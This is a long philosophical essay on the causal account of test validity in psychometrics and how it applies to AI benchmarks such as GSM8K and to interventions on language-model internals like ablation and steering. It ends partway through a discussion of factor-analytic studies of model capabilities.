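# The Causal Account of Test Validity and Interventions on the Internals of AI Models

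## What does it mean to say that an attribute causes a test score?

Psychologists have said since the 1920s that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. According to the causal account of test validity, a view in psychometrics (the science of mental measurement), for a test to measure a property, the property must be real and differences in it must produce differences in the scores. Psychologists developed this account for tests of human beings, where the causal condition is hard to check because nobody can slightly raise a person's intelligence and give the test again. By contrast, a researcher can delete part of an artificial neural network, or retrain it, and see what happens to its scores on the tests that AI developers use to compare their systems.

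A mercury thermometer is the easiest case. Temperature exists, and changes in it make the mercury expand and rise in the tube or contract and fall. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021), a critical study of the causal account, grants that this is plausibly what makes the thermometer a valid measure of temperature. Someone who reads the thermometer infers the cause, temperature, from its effect, the height of the column. Below about −39 °C mercury freezes and the column stops responding, so a careful statement of the thermometer's validity includes a range. Similarly, a written intelligence test is not a valid measure of intelligence for someone who cannot read.

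*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) turned this picture into a definition. A test validly measures an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variations in the scores. A test can be noisy, unfair to some group, or useless in practice and still be valid in this sense. Borsboom admits in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that this view contradicts every paper on validity he knows. Critics have since attacked both conditions.

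The definition depends on what "cause" means. One common reading comes from the interventionist theory in philosophy, and *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) applies it to psychological tests. On this reading, X causes Y if some intervention on X that affects Y only through X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Heating the thermometer's bulb is such an intervention on temperature, and it makes the mercury rise. Squeezing the bulb also makes the mercury rise, but it doesn't change the temperature, so it isn't evidence that temperature moves mercury.

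### A reasoning benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test AI models. GSM8K, one of the older benchmarks, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule requires an exact match with the right answer.

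In the vocabulary of testing, the benchmark is the test and each problem is an item. An item might be "A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty. How many rolls remain?" A model gets a point for answering 18 and nothing for any other answer, and its score is the share of all items it answers correctly. The response process is the series of steps from item to answer, here a multiplication and a subtraction. The attribute is the property that the benchmark's makers want to measure, here the ability to reason through several mathematical steps.

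Under the 2004 definition, GSM8K is a valid measure of that ability if (a) language models have the ability, in differing amounts, and (b) a model with more of it gets more problems right because it has more of it. Condition (a) would be false if "mathematical reasoning" were only a label for a set of unrelated tricks. Even if the ability exists, condition (b) would be false if all the variation in scores had other causes. For example, some models may have seen the problems during training and memorized the answers, and others may write "eighteen rolls" where the scoring rule requires "18".

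Condition (a) can also fail. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 18.5% were meant to measure reasoning. Across all the benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. An attribute is a property that something has, while a construct is a theoretical concept that researchers use to describe an attribute, and it can turn out to describe nothing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which made the term standard, calls a construct a "postulated attribute of people". Chemists of the late eighteenth century, for example, postulated a weightless fluid called caloric to explain heat. Their thermometers worked, but they did not measure caloric, because caloric does not exist.

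The same doubt arises when psychologists give human questionnaires to language models. A model may agree with the sentence "I worry about the future", but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self and a body under threat, and nobody has established that current models have these. The questionnaire may therefore give a model a score for an attribute it does not have.

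### The one-factor equation

Psychometricians write the relation between attribute and score with the help of a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain why scores on different items go together. The simplest such model has one latent variable, or factor:

score = loading × attribute + error

Each test has a fixed loading, a number that expresses how strongly the score responds to the attribute. The error stands for every other influence on the score. For a person taking an intelligence test, Larroulet Philippi lists motivation, the ability to focus and mood. For a language model, one would add the wording of the prompt and the randomness in how the model generates text.

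Suppose every quantity is on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8. Model A stands one unit above average in reasoning and has an error of +0.1, so its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Model B stands half a unit below average and has an error of +0.3, so its score is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = −0.1. A beats B by 1.0. The attribute contributes 1.2 of that, and B's luckier error takes back 0.2. On the causal reading the equation also covers a case that nobody has observed: raise B's reasoning by half a unit, leave everything else alone, and its score should go up by 0.4, to 0.3. (Single items are either right or wrong, so for them psychometricians usually replace the straight line with a curve that gives the probability of a right answer. The idea is the same.)

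If a second benchmark has a loading of 0.6, and the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated to the attribute and to each other, the scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 across models. Among models with equal reasoning ability, the scores will not correlate. Eronen notes that this second property, local independence, is what one would expect if the latent variable is a common cause of the scores and the scores do not influence one another. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, go further, arguing that latent variable models make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real. They add that the causal relation in a model of differences between people need not hold within any one person.

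But an equation can fit the data well without establishing a cause, because it doesn't show which side causes the other, and very different causal structures can produce the same correlations. Eronen's example is intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the traditional explanation is a single general factor. A rival theory explains the data about as well without a general factor, using only separate abilities that strengthen each other as a child develops. To tell the two theories apart, one would want to change something and observe the effects.

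### Two other accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl's own view, the nomological account, gives theory the central place. They hold that we make clear what a thing is by stating the laws in which it occurs. The laws that involve a construct form a "nomological network", which links constructs to each other and to observations. A construct with no path to any observation is inadmissible. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. In Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer, the instrument earned its standing through its place in a growing network. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and found that mercury agreed with it. They then found that mercury gave more regular results (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and finally kinetic theory explained why. Applied to AI, the approach involves checking whether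 scores relate to one another as theory predicts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, which should correlate with each other more closely than either does with a geography quiz. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this the best framework now available for language models, largely because it does not require anyone to prove that reasoning exists inside them.

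On the inferential account, validity is a property of the interpretations and uses of test scores, not of the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it. For him, that judgment must include the social consequences of testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes a procedure for evaluating interpretations and uses, in which one writes out the argument from the test responses to the conclusion, with all its assumptions, and then evaluates each step. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this procedure to machine learning, where the same scores can support a modest conclusion but not a bolder one. From a model's error rate on a benchmark's sample of items, one may infer that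 its expected error on that benchmark is about the same. To infer from the lowest error rate in a group of models that no model could do better on the task, one must also assume that the models are diverse enough, that the dataset is large enough, and that it records the relevant features.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate validity from validation. In Borsboom's terms, validity is a property of a test, and validation is the activity of finding out whether a test has it. Larroulet Philippi compares the difference to the one between a true belief and a justified belief. A thermometer may be valid even if nobody has ever checked it, and many supporting studies do not guarantee that a test is valid. On this distinction, Messick's definition describes a well-conducted validation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary,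 with the causal account stating what has to be true and the argument-based account explaining how to justify believing it. This division seems right, but Messick would not have accepted it, since he counted the justification as validity itself.

The causal account does change what validators should look for. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study the processes that carry the effect of the attribute to the score, and should stop concentrating on how the attribute relates to other attributes. The best evidence would come from control. Borsboom imagines being able to shift a certain Mr. Brown's attitude towards the United Nations by exactly the amount that raises his expected score on one question from 0.90 to 0.92. Someone who could do that would have the strongest possible evidence that the question works. (He does not make such control a requirement, since an attribute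 can cause scores even if nobody is able to alter it.)

Psychologists have occasionally, by accident, come close to intervening on an attribute and observing the effect on test scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention that Porteus, who invented a maze test, found that patients did worse on his mazes after brain operations but showed no impairment on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that his test was therefore the better measure of planfulness. This evidence is suggestive, but the operations were not done to validate tests, and an operation may alter much more than the ability to plan.

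### What researchers can change inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers a question. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from text to text. The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position the model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that works as a running sum. Each layer takes the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention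 heads bring in information from earlier positions. For example, a head at the end of the baker's problem might bring in the number of trays from the beginning. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

Because each component adds a contribution to the sum, a researcher can remove one contribution and let the calculation continue, although later layers then receive a different input. Several of the standard manipulations change activations and leave the weights unchanged. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations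 to strengthen or weaken some feature of the model's behaviour.

Other methods usually alter the weights, and their effects last. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. Editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. Unlearning removes a piece of knowledge or an ability from a trained model.

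This is far more control than Porteus had. A researcher can ablate one attention head, run a thousand problems, then restore the head exactly and run the same problems again. Freiesleben considers whether such work could rescue the causal account for language models, and finds that the mechanisms identified so far mostly concern narrow things, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers. Another problem is that condition (b) is about an attribute, while the researcher manipulates a head, a direction or a set of weights. If an ablation lowers a model's GSM8K score by thirty points, the model may have lost some of its ability to reason, or it may only have lost track of which number belongs to the trays. Can such manipulations supply the causal evidence that condition (b) requires?

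## Why define validity by causation, and what do critics object?

Experiments on the inside of a network bear on test validity only if validity is a matter of causation. When Borsboom and colleagues published their causal definition in 2004, most specialists instead followed Messick, who treated validity as a judgment about evidence. Borsboom notes in his thesis that psychologists disagree about nearly everything else in measurement, and that their agreement on this topic worried him.

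### Fact and evidence

In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate four questions: what it means for a test to be valid, how we can know that it is, how to investigate it, and when and how to use the scores. They complain that the literature has neglected the first question in favour of the other three. Borsboom later gave up that paper's conclusion but kept the separation. The 2004 definition answers only the first question, so it makes validity a matter of fact, independent of the evidence for it.

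Borsboom also argues that validity belongs to tests, not to interpretations of their scores. He gives a deliberately absurd example, a "number test" with one instruction: write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and there is strong evidence for this because the numbers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is therefore valid even though the test plainly isn't.

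A defender of Messick could answer that he only meant interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". But an interpretation of that form is true exactly when the test measures the attribute, so the question is still about the test. This argument seems right, but it doesn't count against Kane's procedure as a way of finding out whether a test measures something, and Borsboom doesn't claim that it does.

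### Why correlations are not enough

Under the nomological account, researchers test a construct by checking whether scores correlate as theory predicts. Suppose the theory is that intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour. A new test correlates at 0.5 with a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, as predicted. But a measure of years of schooling might show the same two correlations. Borsboom objects that psychology has no theory detailed enough to pick out a single attribute.

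Even a perfect correlation between a test and an attribute doesn't make the test a valid measure of that attribute. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on how violent the discharge was and how far away it happened. A sound meter still measures only the thunder, because the brightness of the flash doesn't affect it.

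A test can also be valid where there is no correlation. If we use a metre stick to measure, without error, a set of rods that are all exactly the same length, the correlation between true and measured length is zero (strictly speaking, undefined), but the metre stick still works. The correlation depends on how much the attribute varies in the group, whereas the causal claim is that the readings would differ if the rods differed in length.

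Larger language models tend to do better on almost every benchmark, so almost any two benchmarks correlate across models of different sizes. A correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is therefore rather weak evidence that either one measures reasoning.

Borsboom adds that a test built for high correlations with some outcome will usually be a poor measuring instrument. Questions that measure the same attribute overlap, so each new one adds little to a prediction. Someone who wants to predict who will join group discussions does better with questions that each add different information, but those questions will probably not measure a single attribute. Such a test can still be useful, since people often want prediction.

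### Studying the response process

Correlations can't show what a test measures, so Borsboom and colleagues argue that validators should study the response process instead. Borsboom observes that natural scientists seldom build an instrument without some idea of how it will work, and that they explain what it measures by describing the mechanism. Psychologists, by contrast, have tended to build the test first and then use correlations to work out what it measures.

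The paper's example of the better way is the balance-scale task. A child sees a beam with weights on evenly spaced pegs on both sides of the pivot, and says which side will go down or whether the beam will balance. The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules. The simplest is to compare only the number of weights. A child using the second rule also compares distances, but only when the weights are equal. A child using the third always considers both, and guesses when they conflict. The fourth rule, which is the correct one, is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

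Each rule leads to its own pattern of answers:

| Left side / right side | Weight only | Distance as tie-breaker | Both, guessing in conflicts | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 2 / 3 weights on peg 4 | balance | right | right | right |
| 4 weights on peg 2 / 2 weights on peg 3 | left | left | guess | left |
| 3 weights on peg 2 / 2 weights on peg 4 | left | left | guess | right |

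Here the attribute is the rule the child follows, and we can explain step by step how different rules lead to different answers. The total score would be much less informative. A child who uses distance as a tie-breaker gets two of the three problems right, while a child who guesses among three options in conflicts gets about 1.7 right on average, despite having the more advanced rule.

Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, used latent class analysis to check whether real answers fall into such patterns. This statistical method sorts people into unobserved groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Among 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8, they found groups that answered by rule, though some of the rules were not Siegler's. So the data could correct the theory of the response process as well as support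 it.

This is better evidence than a correlation between total scores, but it is still indirect, because nobody moved a child from one rule to another and watched the answers change. Children also do not always stick to a rule, and some psychologists explain the children's answers by a weighted sum of weight and distance.

### How much of the score must the attribute cause?

The definition requires that variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores, but it doesn't specify how many. Larroulet Philippi argues that this gap creates a dilemma.

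If a test were valid only when all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, changed the score, no real intelligence test would be valid. A test with finitely many questions can't register every small difference in intelligence, and two people of unequal ability may both answer everything correctly. Scores also change with motivation and mood. Larroulet Philippi doubts that even the best instruments in physics always meet this standard.

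If validity instead requires only that some variations in the attribute cause some variations in the score, then an accurate survey of leisure travel can be a valid measure of intelligence. In a country with good public schools and strict laws against discrimination in hiring, intelligence probably has some effect on income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure. Causes usually work along such chains, so intelligence probably has some effect on leisure travel. An ordinary intelligence test would also be a valid measure of motivation and of air pollution on the day of the test, because both affect scores.

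Larroulet Philippi expects Borsboom and colleagues to reply that a valid test need not be a good one. On this view, the travel survey would be valid for intelligence but terrible at measuring it, which sounds absurd only because we are used to treating "valid" as praise. Borsboom says much of this in his thesis. He separates whether a test measures an attribute, a yes-or-no question, from how well it does so, which is a matter of things like precision and bias. He accepts that an IQ test is also valid for dyslexia and motivation.

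He illustrates this with a lawn. The height of grass can measure the genetic quality of its seeds, but if a gardener has just mown half of the lawn, height also measures where the gardener mowed. The remedy is to compare only unmown grass. Similarly, someone who wants to measure intelligence should leave people with dyslexia out of the comparison or find a way to stop dyslexia from affecting the scores.

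But Borsboom is not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he describes a valid test as a gateway that lets through the effect of the intended attribute and blocks many others. That is a stronger requirement than "some", and he doesn't say how much blocking is enough.

Larroulet Philippi answers that there is no point in singling out tests that are valid but bad, since they support our inferences no better than invalid ones do. He adds that the new usage would confuse people. Critics who call a test biased usually mean that it is invalid, and they would now have to say that it is biased but valid. In his view, we call an instrument valid to certify it for the inferences we want to make, so validity depends on the research purpose.

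The complaint about usage is fair, but the other answer seems too hasty to me. If the attribute affects the score at all, it is worth trying to shut out the other influences, as with the unmown grass, but otherwise shutting them out achieves nothing. So even when a test is bad, it is useful to know whether the attribute affects the score.

### The sleeping drug

Larroulet Philippi argues that we cannot avoid the dilemma by requiring some intermediate amount of causal influence, because no fixed threshold will work. His main case is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a set of seventeen questions that psychiatrists and drug researchers use widely. We will assume that depression substantially affects the answers.

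Researchers can use a depression scale to find out whether depression is more common in one region than in another, if the scale ranks people in the right order and the scores in the two regions are distributed in a suitable way. Now suppose that a drug company uses the same scale to test a sleeping drug as an antidepressant. Depression causes insomnia, so the scale includes questions about sleep. A patient who takes the drug sleeps through the night, and her score falls from 20 to 16, although she is as depressed as before. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga, from whom Larroulet Philippi takes the case, warns that researchers might conclude from a trial that such a drug is effective against depression.

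In the regional survey, differences in sleep may mostly reflect differences in depression. The drug changes sleep directly, so it changes the score without changing depression. So even with solid evidence that an attribute causes a score, we can't assume that a particular change in the score came from the attribute. Similarly, training a language model to write "18" instead of "eighteen rolls" would raise its GSM8K score without making it better at math.

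I think this is the most important of Larroulet Philippi's points, and it holds however we define "valid". A defender of the 2004 definition can say that the Hamilton scale remains valid and that the trial used it badly, but the drug company would still have been wrong about its drug.

One might also give up the threshold and say that validity comes in degrees. Larroulet Philippi considers measuring the degree by a standard formula for causal strength:

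strength = P(positive result | depressed) − P(positive result | not depressed)

Take two tests for depression. Test A flags every depressed person and also 40% of the others, so its strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Test B flags only 60% of depressed people but nobody else, so its strength is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. A doctor who wants to rule out depression needs A, because A never misses a case. A doctor who wants to be sure that a patient is depressed needs B, because B never raises a false alarm. The formula rates the tests as equal, and neither is better for both purposes. (Larroulet Philippi's own three examples all have a strength of 0, which means that none of them responds to depression at all, but the argument works with better tests.)

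Borsboom had already used a trade-off of this kind. He imagines two IQ tests. Intelligence accounts for more of the variation in scores on the first test, but that test is biased against women. He sees no way to weigh one merit against the other to decide which test is more valid, and concludes that validity has no degrees. Larroulet Philippi agrees that there is no general ranking, but concludes that we have to name a purpose before we can call a test valid.

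### When the attribute is ill-defined

Someone who finds the 2004 definition too lenient may still accept part of it. Eronen proposes a minimal causal condition, under which an outcome is a valid measure of something only if that thing has a causal effect on the outcome. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't make the travel survey valid. It also doesn't require anyone to know how the effect comes about.

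To reject the condition, a critic would need an example of a valid measure that its target does not affect. Any reliable correlation between the two would then need another explanation. The measurement might affect its target, or the two might overlap in meaning, but neither would be a case of measuring the target. The remaining possibility is a common cause. For example, low air pressure brings storms and also moves a barometer, so barometers help to predict storms. But if something other than the common cause changed the target, the reading would not change with it.

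Eronen argues that much of psychology has trouble meeting even this weak condition, because its concepts are ill-defined. His main example is "impaired concentration", a symptom that clinicians ask about in questionnaires. Patients use the phrase for at least three experiences: their mind goes blank, unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or they drift off topic. These experiences probably have different causes and effects. For example, patients whose minds go blank might say yes to a different question than patients who drift off topic.

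A one-factor model of the questionnaire would nevertheless contain a single variable called impaired concentration. On Eronen's analysis, nothing corresponds to that variable, so it can't cause the answers, and the questionnaire fails the causal condition. "Reasoning" in a language model might similarly split into, for example, doing arithmetic and keeping track of what each number refers to.

Eronen thinks statistics can't tell us whether we have one attribute or three. As with general intelligence, different causal structures can fit the same scores. Programs that search for causal structure either need much causal knowledge to start with or make strong assumptions that he thinks can't be justified in psychology.

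Eronen's argument is stronger for "impaired concentration", where he can name the separate phenomena, than for psychology as a whole. For most other concepts, he argues that psychologists have no justification for assuming that the condition holds, because definitions are unclear and the brain, with some 87 billion neurons, is complex. But this is a point about validation, since an intelligence test might satisfy the condition even if nobody is justified in saying so. The failure of "impaired concentration" to satisfy it may also be fixable, since separate questionnaires for blanking, intrusive thoughts and drifting could each satisfy it.

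Eronen distinguishes "hard" measurement, as in physics, from "soft" measurement, in which people produce data by answering questionnaires and tests. He requires hard measurement to meet the causal condition. For soft measurement he recommends an argument-based approach like Kane's, in which a test can have a degree of validity for a particular use, so psychologists can keep testing people. Intelligence scores can predict school results, for example, even if no single thing called intelligence causes either.

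### Does the attribute have to be real?

Empiricists, in the sense used here, hold that theoretical concepts are useful fictions that summarize observations. They can still use the one-factor equation, because it reproduces the correlations between benchmarks and its algebra doesn't require the factor to stand for anything inside the models. Why, then, should anyone who uses a latent variable model accept condition (a)?

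Borsboom and colleagues hold that the models don't make consistent sense without that belief. One reason, Borsboom writes in his thesis, is that an attribute we construct from the scores can't also produce them. Eronen adds that local independence, which we would expect if the scores had a common cause, is hard to justify if the attribute only summarizes the scores.

Neither argument will persuade an empiricist who gives up causal talk and cares only whether the equation fits. But a summary of past scores gives us no reason to expect that a model's score would rise if someone improved its reasoning, and a researcher who intervenes on a network wants to know what such a change would do.

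Borsboom accepts that some useful variables are summaries. For example, researchers compute socioeconomic status from variables like income and education. On this definition, a raise improves a person's status, but status doesn't cause the income. He calls this indexing rather than measurement, and says that the question of validity doesn't arise for it. An average over several AI benchmarks is also an index, unless someone can show that a shared attribute affects the scores on all of them.

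The requirement that the attribute "exists" is also less clear than it first appears. Borsboom discusses rating how aggressive Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse are in a random five minutes of film. He agrees that their aggression is invented, but the rater still supposes that the characters differ in aggression overall and that this difference shows up in the sample. Larroulet Philippi adds that some anti-realists, such as followers of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, can arguably accept causal explanations too.

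Larroulet Philippi reports a related point that the philosopher Brian Hood made in 2009. The 2004 definition does not by itself imply that any psychological attribute is real. That follows only if we add that some psychological test is valid. Someone who doesn't know whether intelligence exists can therefore accept the definition and use Messick's or Kane's methods to judge whether a particular test meets it.

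This reconciles much of the causal and inferential accounts, but not their disagreement about consequences. Suppose that an employer uses an accurate test of mathematical reasoning to choose gardeners, and turns away good candidates as a result. Messick takes this harm into account when judging validity, whereas Borsboom holds that the test is as valid as before and that the employer should stop using it to choose gardeners.

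## Is the causal claim about one model or about differences between models?

The 2004 definition doesn't specify whether the variations are within one model or between models. Suppose model A beats model B on GSM8K. A between-model claim is that a difference in reasoning ability caused the gap. A within-model claim is about what causes one model's answers, for example that A solves the baker's problem because of its reasoning ability and would solve fewer such problems if it had less. An experiment on A's internals gives direct evidence only about the within-model claim. We can't assume that if one claim is true, the other is too. Borsboom and colleagues argued in their 2003 paper on latent variables that we can learn almost nothing about what goes on in any one person from a statistical model of differences between people.

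### Repeating the test on one person

A latent variable model might give John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average, a probability of 0.70 of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. This could mean that John would answer correctly 70% of the time if he could try again and again. It could also mean that 70% of people at John's level always get the item right and 30% always get it wrong. The results of a single test session fit both readings equally well.

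To connect claims about differences between people with claims about one person, psychologists need local homogeneity, the assumption that the same latent structure holds within each person as across the population. Ellis and van den Wollenberg proved in 1993 that this doesn't follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model. Psychologists also can't test it, because a person would remember earlier answers. They would have to reset the person between trials, which the literature calls "intermediate brainwashing".

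A language model keeps nothing from an earlier run unless someone puts the earlier text into its input, so a researcher can give it the same problem a thousand times from the same starting state and count the right answers. Suppose ten models have the same overall ability, and 70% of their answers to an item are right. Each model might be right in about 70% of its runs, or seven models might always be right and the other three always wrong. A short experiment with repeated runs can show which is the case for language models, but not for people, because they can't be returned to the same starting state.

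Running the model a thousand times still does not vary the attribute. The weights are the same in every run, so the model's reasoning ability is too, and its answers differ only because it picks tokens partly at random. In the one-factor equation, we can learn about the error from the thousand runs, but not about the loading. Borsboom and colleagues make the same point about people. They write that "a constant cannot be a cause", and the standard measurement model treats a person's position on the latent variable as fixed.

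### Einstein and the fruit fly

One might reply that hypothetical variation is enough. Einstein's intelligence didn't change while he took an IQ test, but if he had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower.

Borsboom and colleagues ask what it means to say that Einstein would have scored lower on the test if he had been less intelligent. We might mean that with John's intelligence, he would have scored as John did, but our only evidence for this is that John is less intelligent and scored lower. Similarly, we readily agree that Einstein would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly, because we know how stupidly fruit flies behave. Both claims compare Einstein with others, although they appear to describe a force at work inside him. The data support only the claim that we would have recorded a lower score if we had drawn a less intelligent person from the population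 in his place.

They also describe how Einstein might complete the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. The steps include perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. Two equally intelligent people may also fail the same item for different reasons, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his mind. In a thermometer, by contrast, the same process produces every reading.

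The number series example is the weaker part of the argument, because a description of a process can leave out one of its causes. A description of a car journey may list every turn without mentioning the engine's power, even though a weaker engine would have made the journey slower. Borsboom and colleagues do accept that some other concept of intelligence might describe a cause inside a person. They deny only that a model of differences between people can establish it.

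Height works the same way within a person as between people. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the upper shelves of the library. We can make him taller with platform shoes, and for reaching shelves he is then exchangeable with a taller person. The same would need to be shown for intelligence, and nobody has shown it.

With language models, researchers can at least check whether an intervention produces the same kind of difference that exists between ordinary models. Suppose an ablation lowers a strong model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 80 to 60. Researchers can compare the damaged model with an ordinary model that scores 60, to see whether the two solve the same problems and also match on other tests. If they do, that is some evidence that the ablation moved the model along the dimension on which ordinary models differ.

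### Four models and one ablation

Here are the scores of four imaginary models on two tests, with one further row for the best model after a researcher has ablated one of its components:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 85 |
| D after the ablation | 30 | 84 |

Across the four intact models the correlation is perfect, since each scores five points higher on the second test. A one-factor model with a loading of 1 on both tests and no error fits exactly. (Nobody should take a fit to four models seriously, but the same thing could happen with four thousand.)

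If the factor were also a single cause inside D, anything that lowered D's position on it should lower both scores. The ablated D scores 30 on the first test, so it should score 35 on the second, but it scores 84. The ablation lowers D's first score by fifty points and its second by one, so the two tests do not share the ablated component as a cause, at least not to nearly the same degree. The ablated D also isn't exchangeable with any model in the population.

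The correlation can still be perfect. Suppose the first test depends on one component and the second on another, and developers who spend more on training get better versions of both. The scores will rise together across models even though neither component affects the other test.

D may still contain a different component that both tests need, and removing that one might give (30, 35). The ablated component may also have nothing to do with reasoning, since the way a researcher ablates a component affects what the model loses. So the example doesn't prove that the tests measure different attributes, but it does show that we can't infer a common cause inside D from the factor's fit alone.

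Borsboom and colleagues report a similar mismatch, on a larger scale, in computer simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues. The simulated individuals had different latent structures. For example, one person's scores over time followed a one-factor model, while another's followed a two-factor model. Yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between individuals at a single moment excellently, even if most of the individuals had some other structure. A factor model could therefore fit a leaderboard very well even if each language model on it worked in its own way.

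### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues use this gap to sort constructs into three kinds. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes differences within and between individuals. Arousal may be an example, since I may differ from you today in the same way that I differ from how I was yesterday. A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure across the population but different structures within different people. Psychological distress, for instance, might have one dimension for some people and several for others. A locally irrelevant construct describes differences between people but not variation within any of them. A perfectly stable trait would be locally irrelevant, because repeated measurements of one person would show only noise. They suggest thinking of such a trait as an emergent property of the population that its individual members lack.

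They expect locally homogeneous constructs to be rare in psychology, and they find it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say which kind intelligence is.

A finished language model's reasoning ability isn't necessarily locally irrelevant just because its weights are fixed. Einstein's height was also fixed on any given afternoon, but it still affected which shelves he could reach. An intervention can change a model's reasoning ability even if it doesn't change over time. If weakening the same kind of component in many models moved all their scores along the line from (80, 85) to (20, 25), reasoning would look locally homogeneous. If one model ended up at (30, 35) and another at (30, 84), it would look heterogeneous, and the factor from the leaderboard would be a poor guide to any particular model's internals.

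### Weinberger's objection

In his 2015 article *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects the idea of a cause that acts only between people. Borsboom (2015) sets out the argument and replies to it in *What is causal about individual differences?*

The argument uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which do(X = x) means an intervention that sets X to x. On this theory, if X causes Y in a population, it must cause Y in at least one subpopulation. Weinberger infers that it must do so for at least one individual. For example, if smoking causes cancer in a population, it must cause cancer in at least one person. Someone who says that differences in general intelligence cause differences in IQ scores is therefore committed to claims such as "if we changed John's intelligence, his scores would change". The factor model would then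 have a causal reading only under local homogeneity.

Borsboom answers that a position on a latent variable is not like smoking. Whether John smokes doesn't depend on anyone else. But if the latent variable has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then "John's position is 1" means only that 84% of the population are below him. There are therefore two ways to move John from 1 to 0. We can make John less intelligent, or we can leave him alone and raise the rest of the population until the mean is where John is:

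new position = (1 − 1) / 1 = 0

John's test score relative to the average would then fall too, as the factor model predicts, although nothing has happened inside him. Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali got the yellow jersey because he finished first, but he could have finished second and missed out on the jersey without riding any slower, if someone else had ridden faster.

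Similarly, a language model often drops down a leaderboard when better models appear, even though its weights haven't changed.

The reply seems to block the claim that a within-person reading follows by logic alone, but it does little to defend the purely relative reading. Borsboom himself doesn't find that reading desirable, plausible or sensible. People who look for genes for intelligence or study how antidepressants affect depression want to know what happens in a person. On the relative reading, the sentence about John's position would even lose its meaning if everyone else died. Someone who asks whether GSM8K measures reasoning is asking about an ability that a model would keep if all other models were deleted.

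Weinberger is probably right about the claims that people make with benchmarks. If differences in reasoning cause differences in GSM8K scores, there must be some model whose score would change if we changed its reasoning. Experiments on single models are therefore relevant to claims about differences between models. But if a factor fits the scores on a leaderboard, we still can't infer that it is a cause inside each model.

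### Factor models of AI populations

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), the first factor study of language models, used data from just 29 models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors fit the data poorly. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.90 by convention, was 0.70. The RMSEA, a measure of error that should be at most 0.10, was 0.26.

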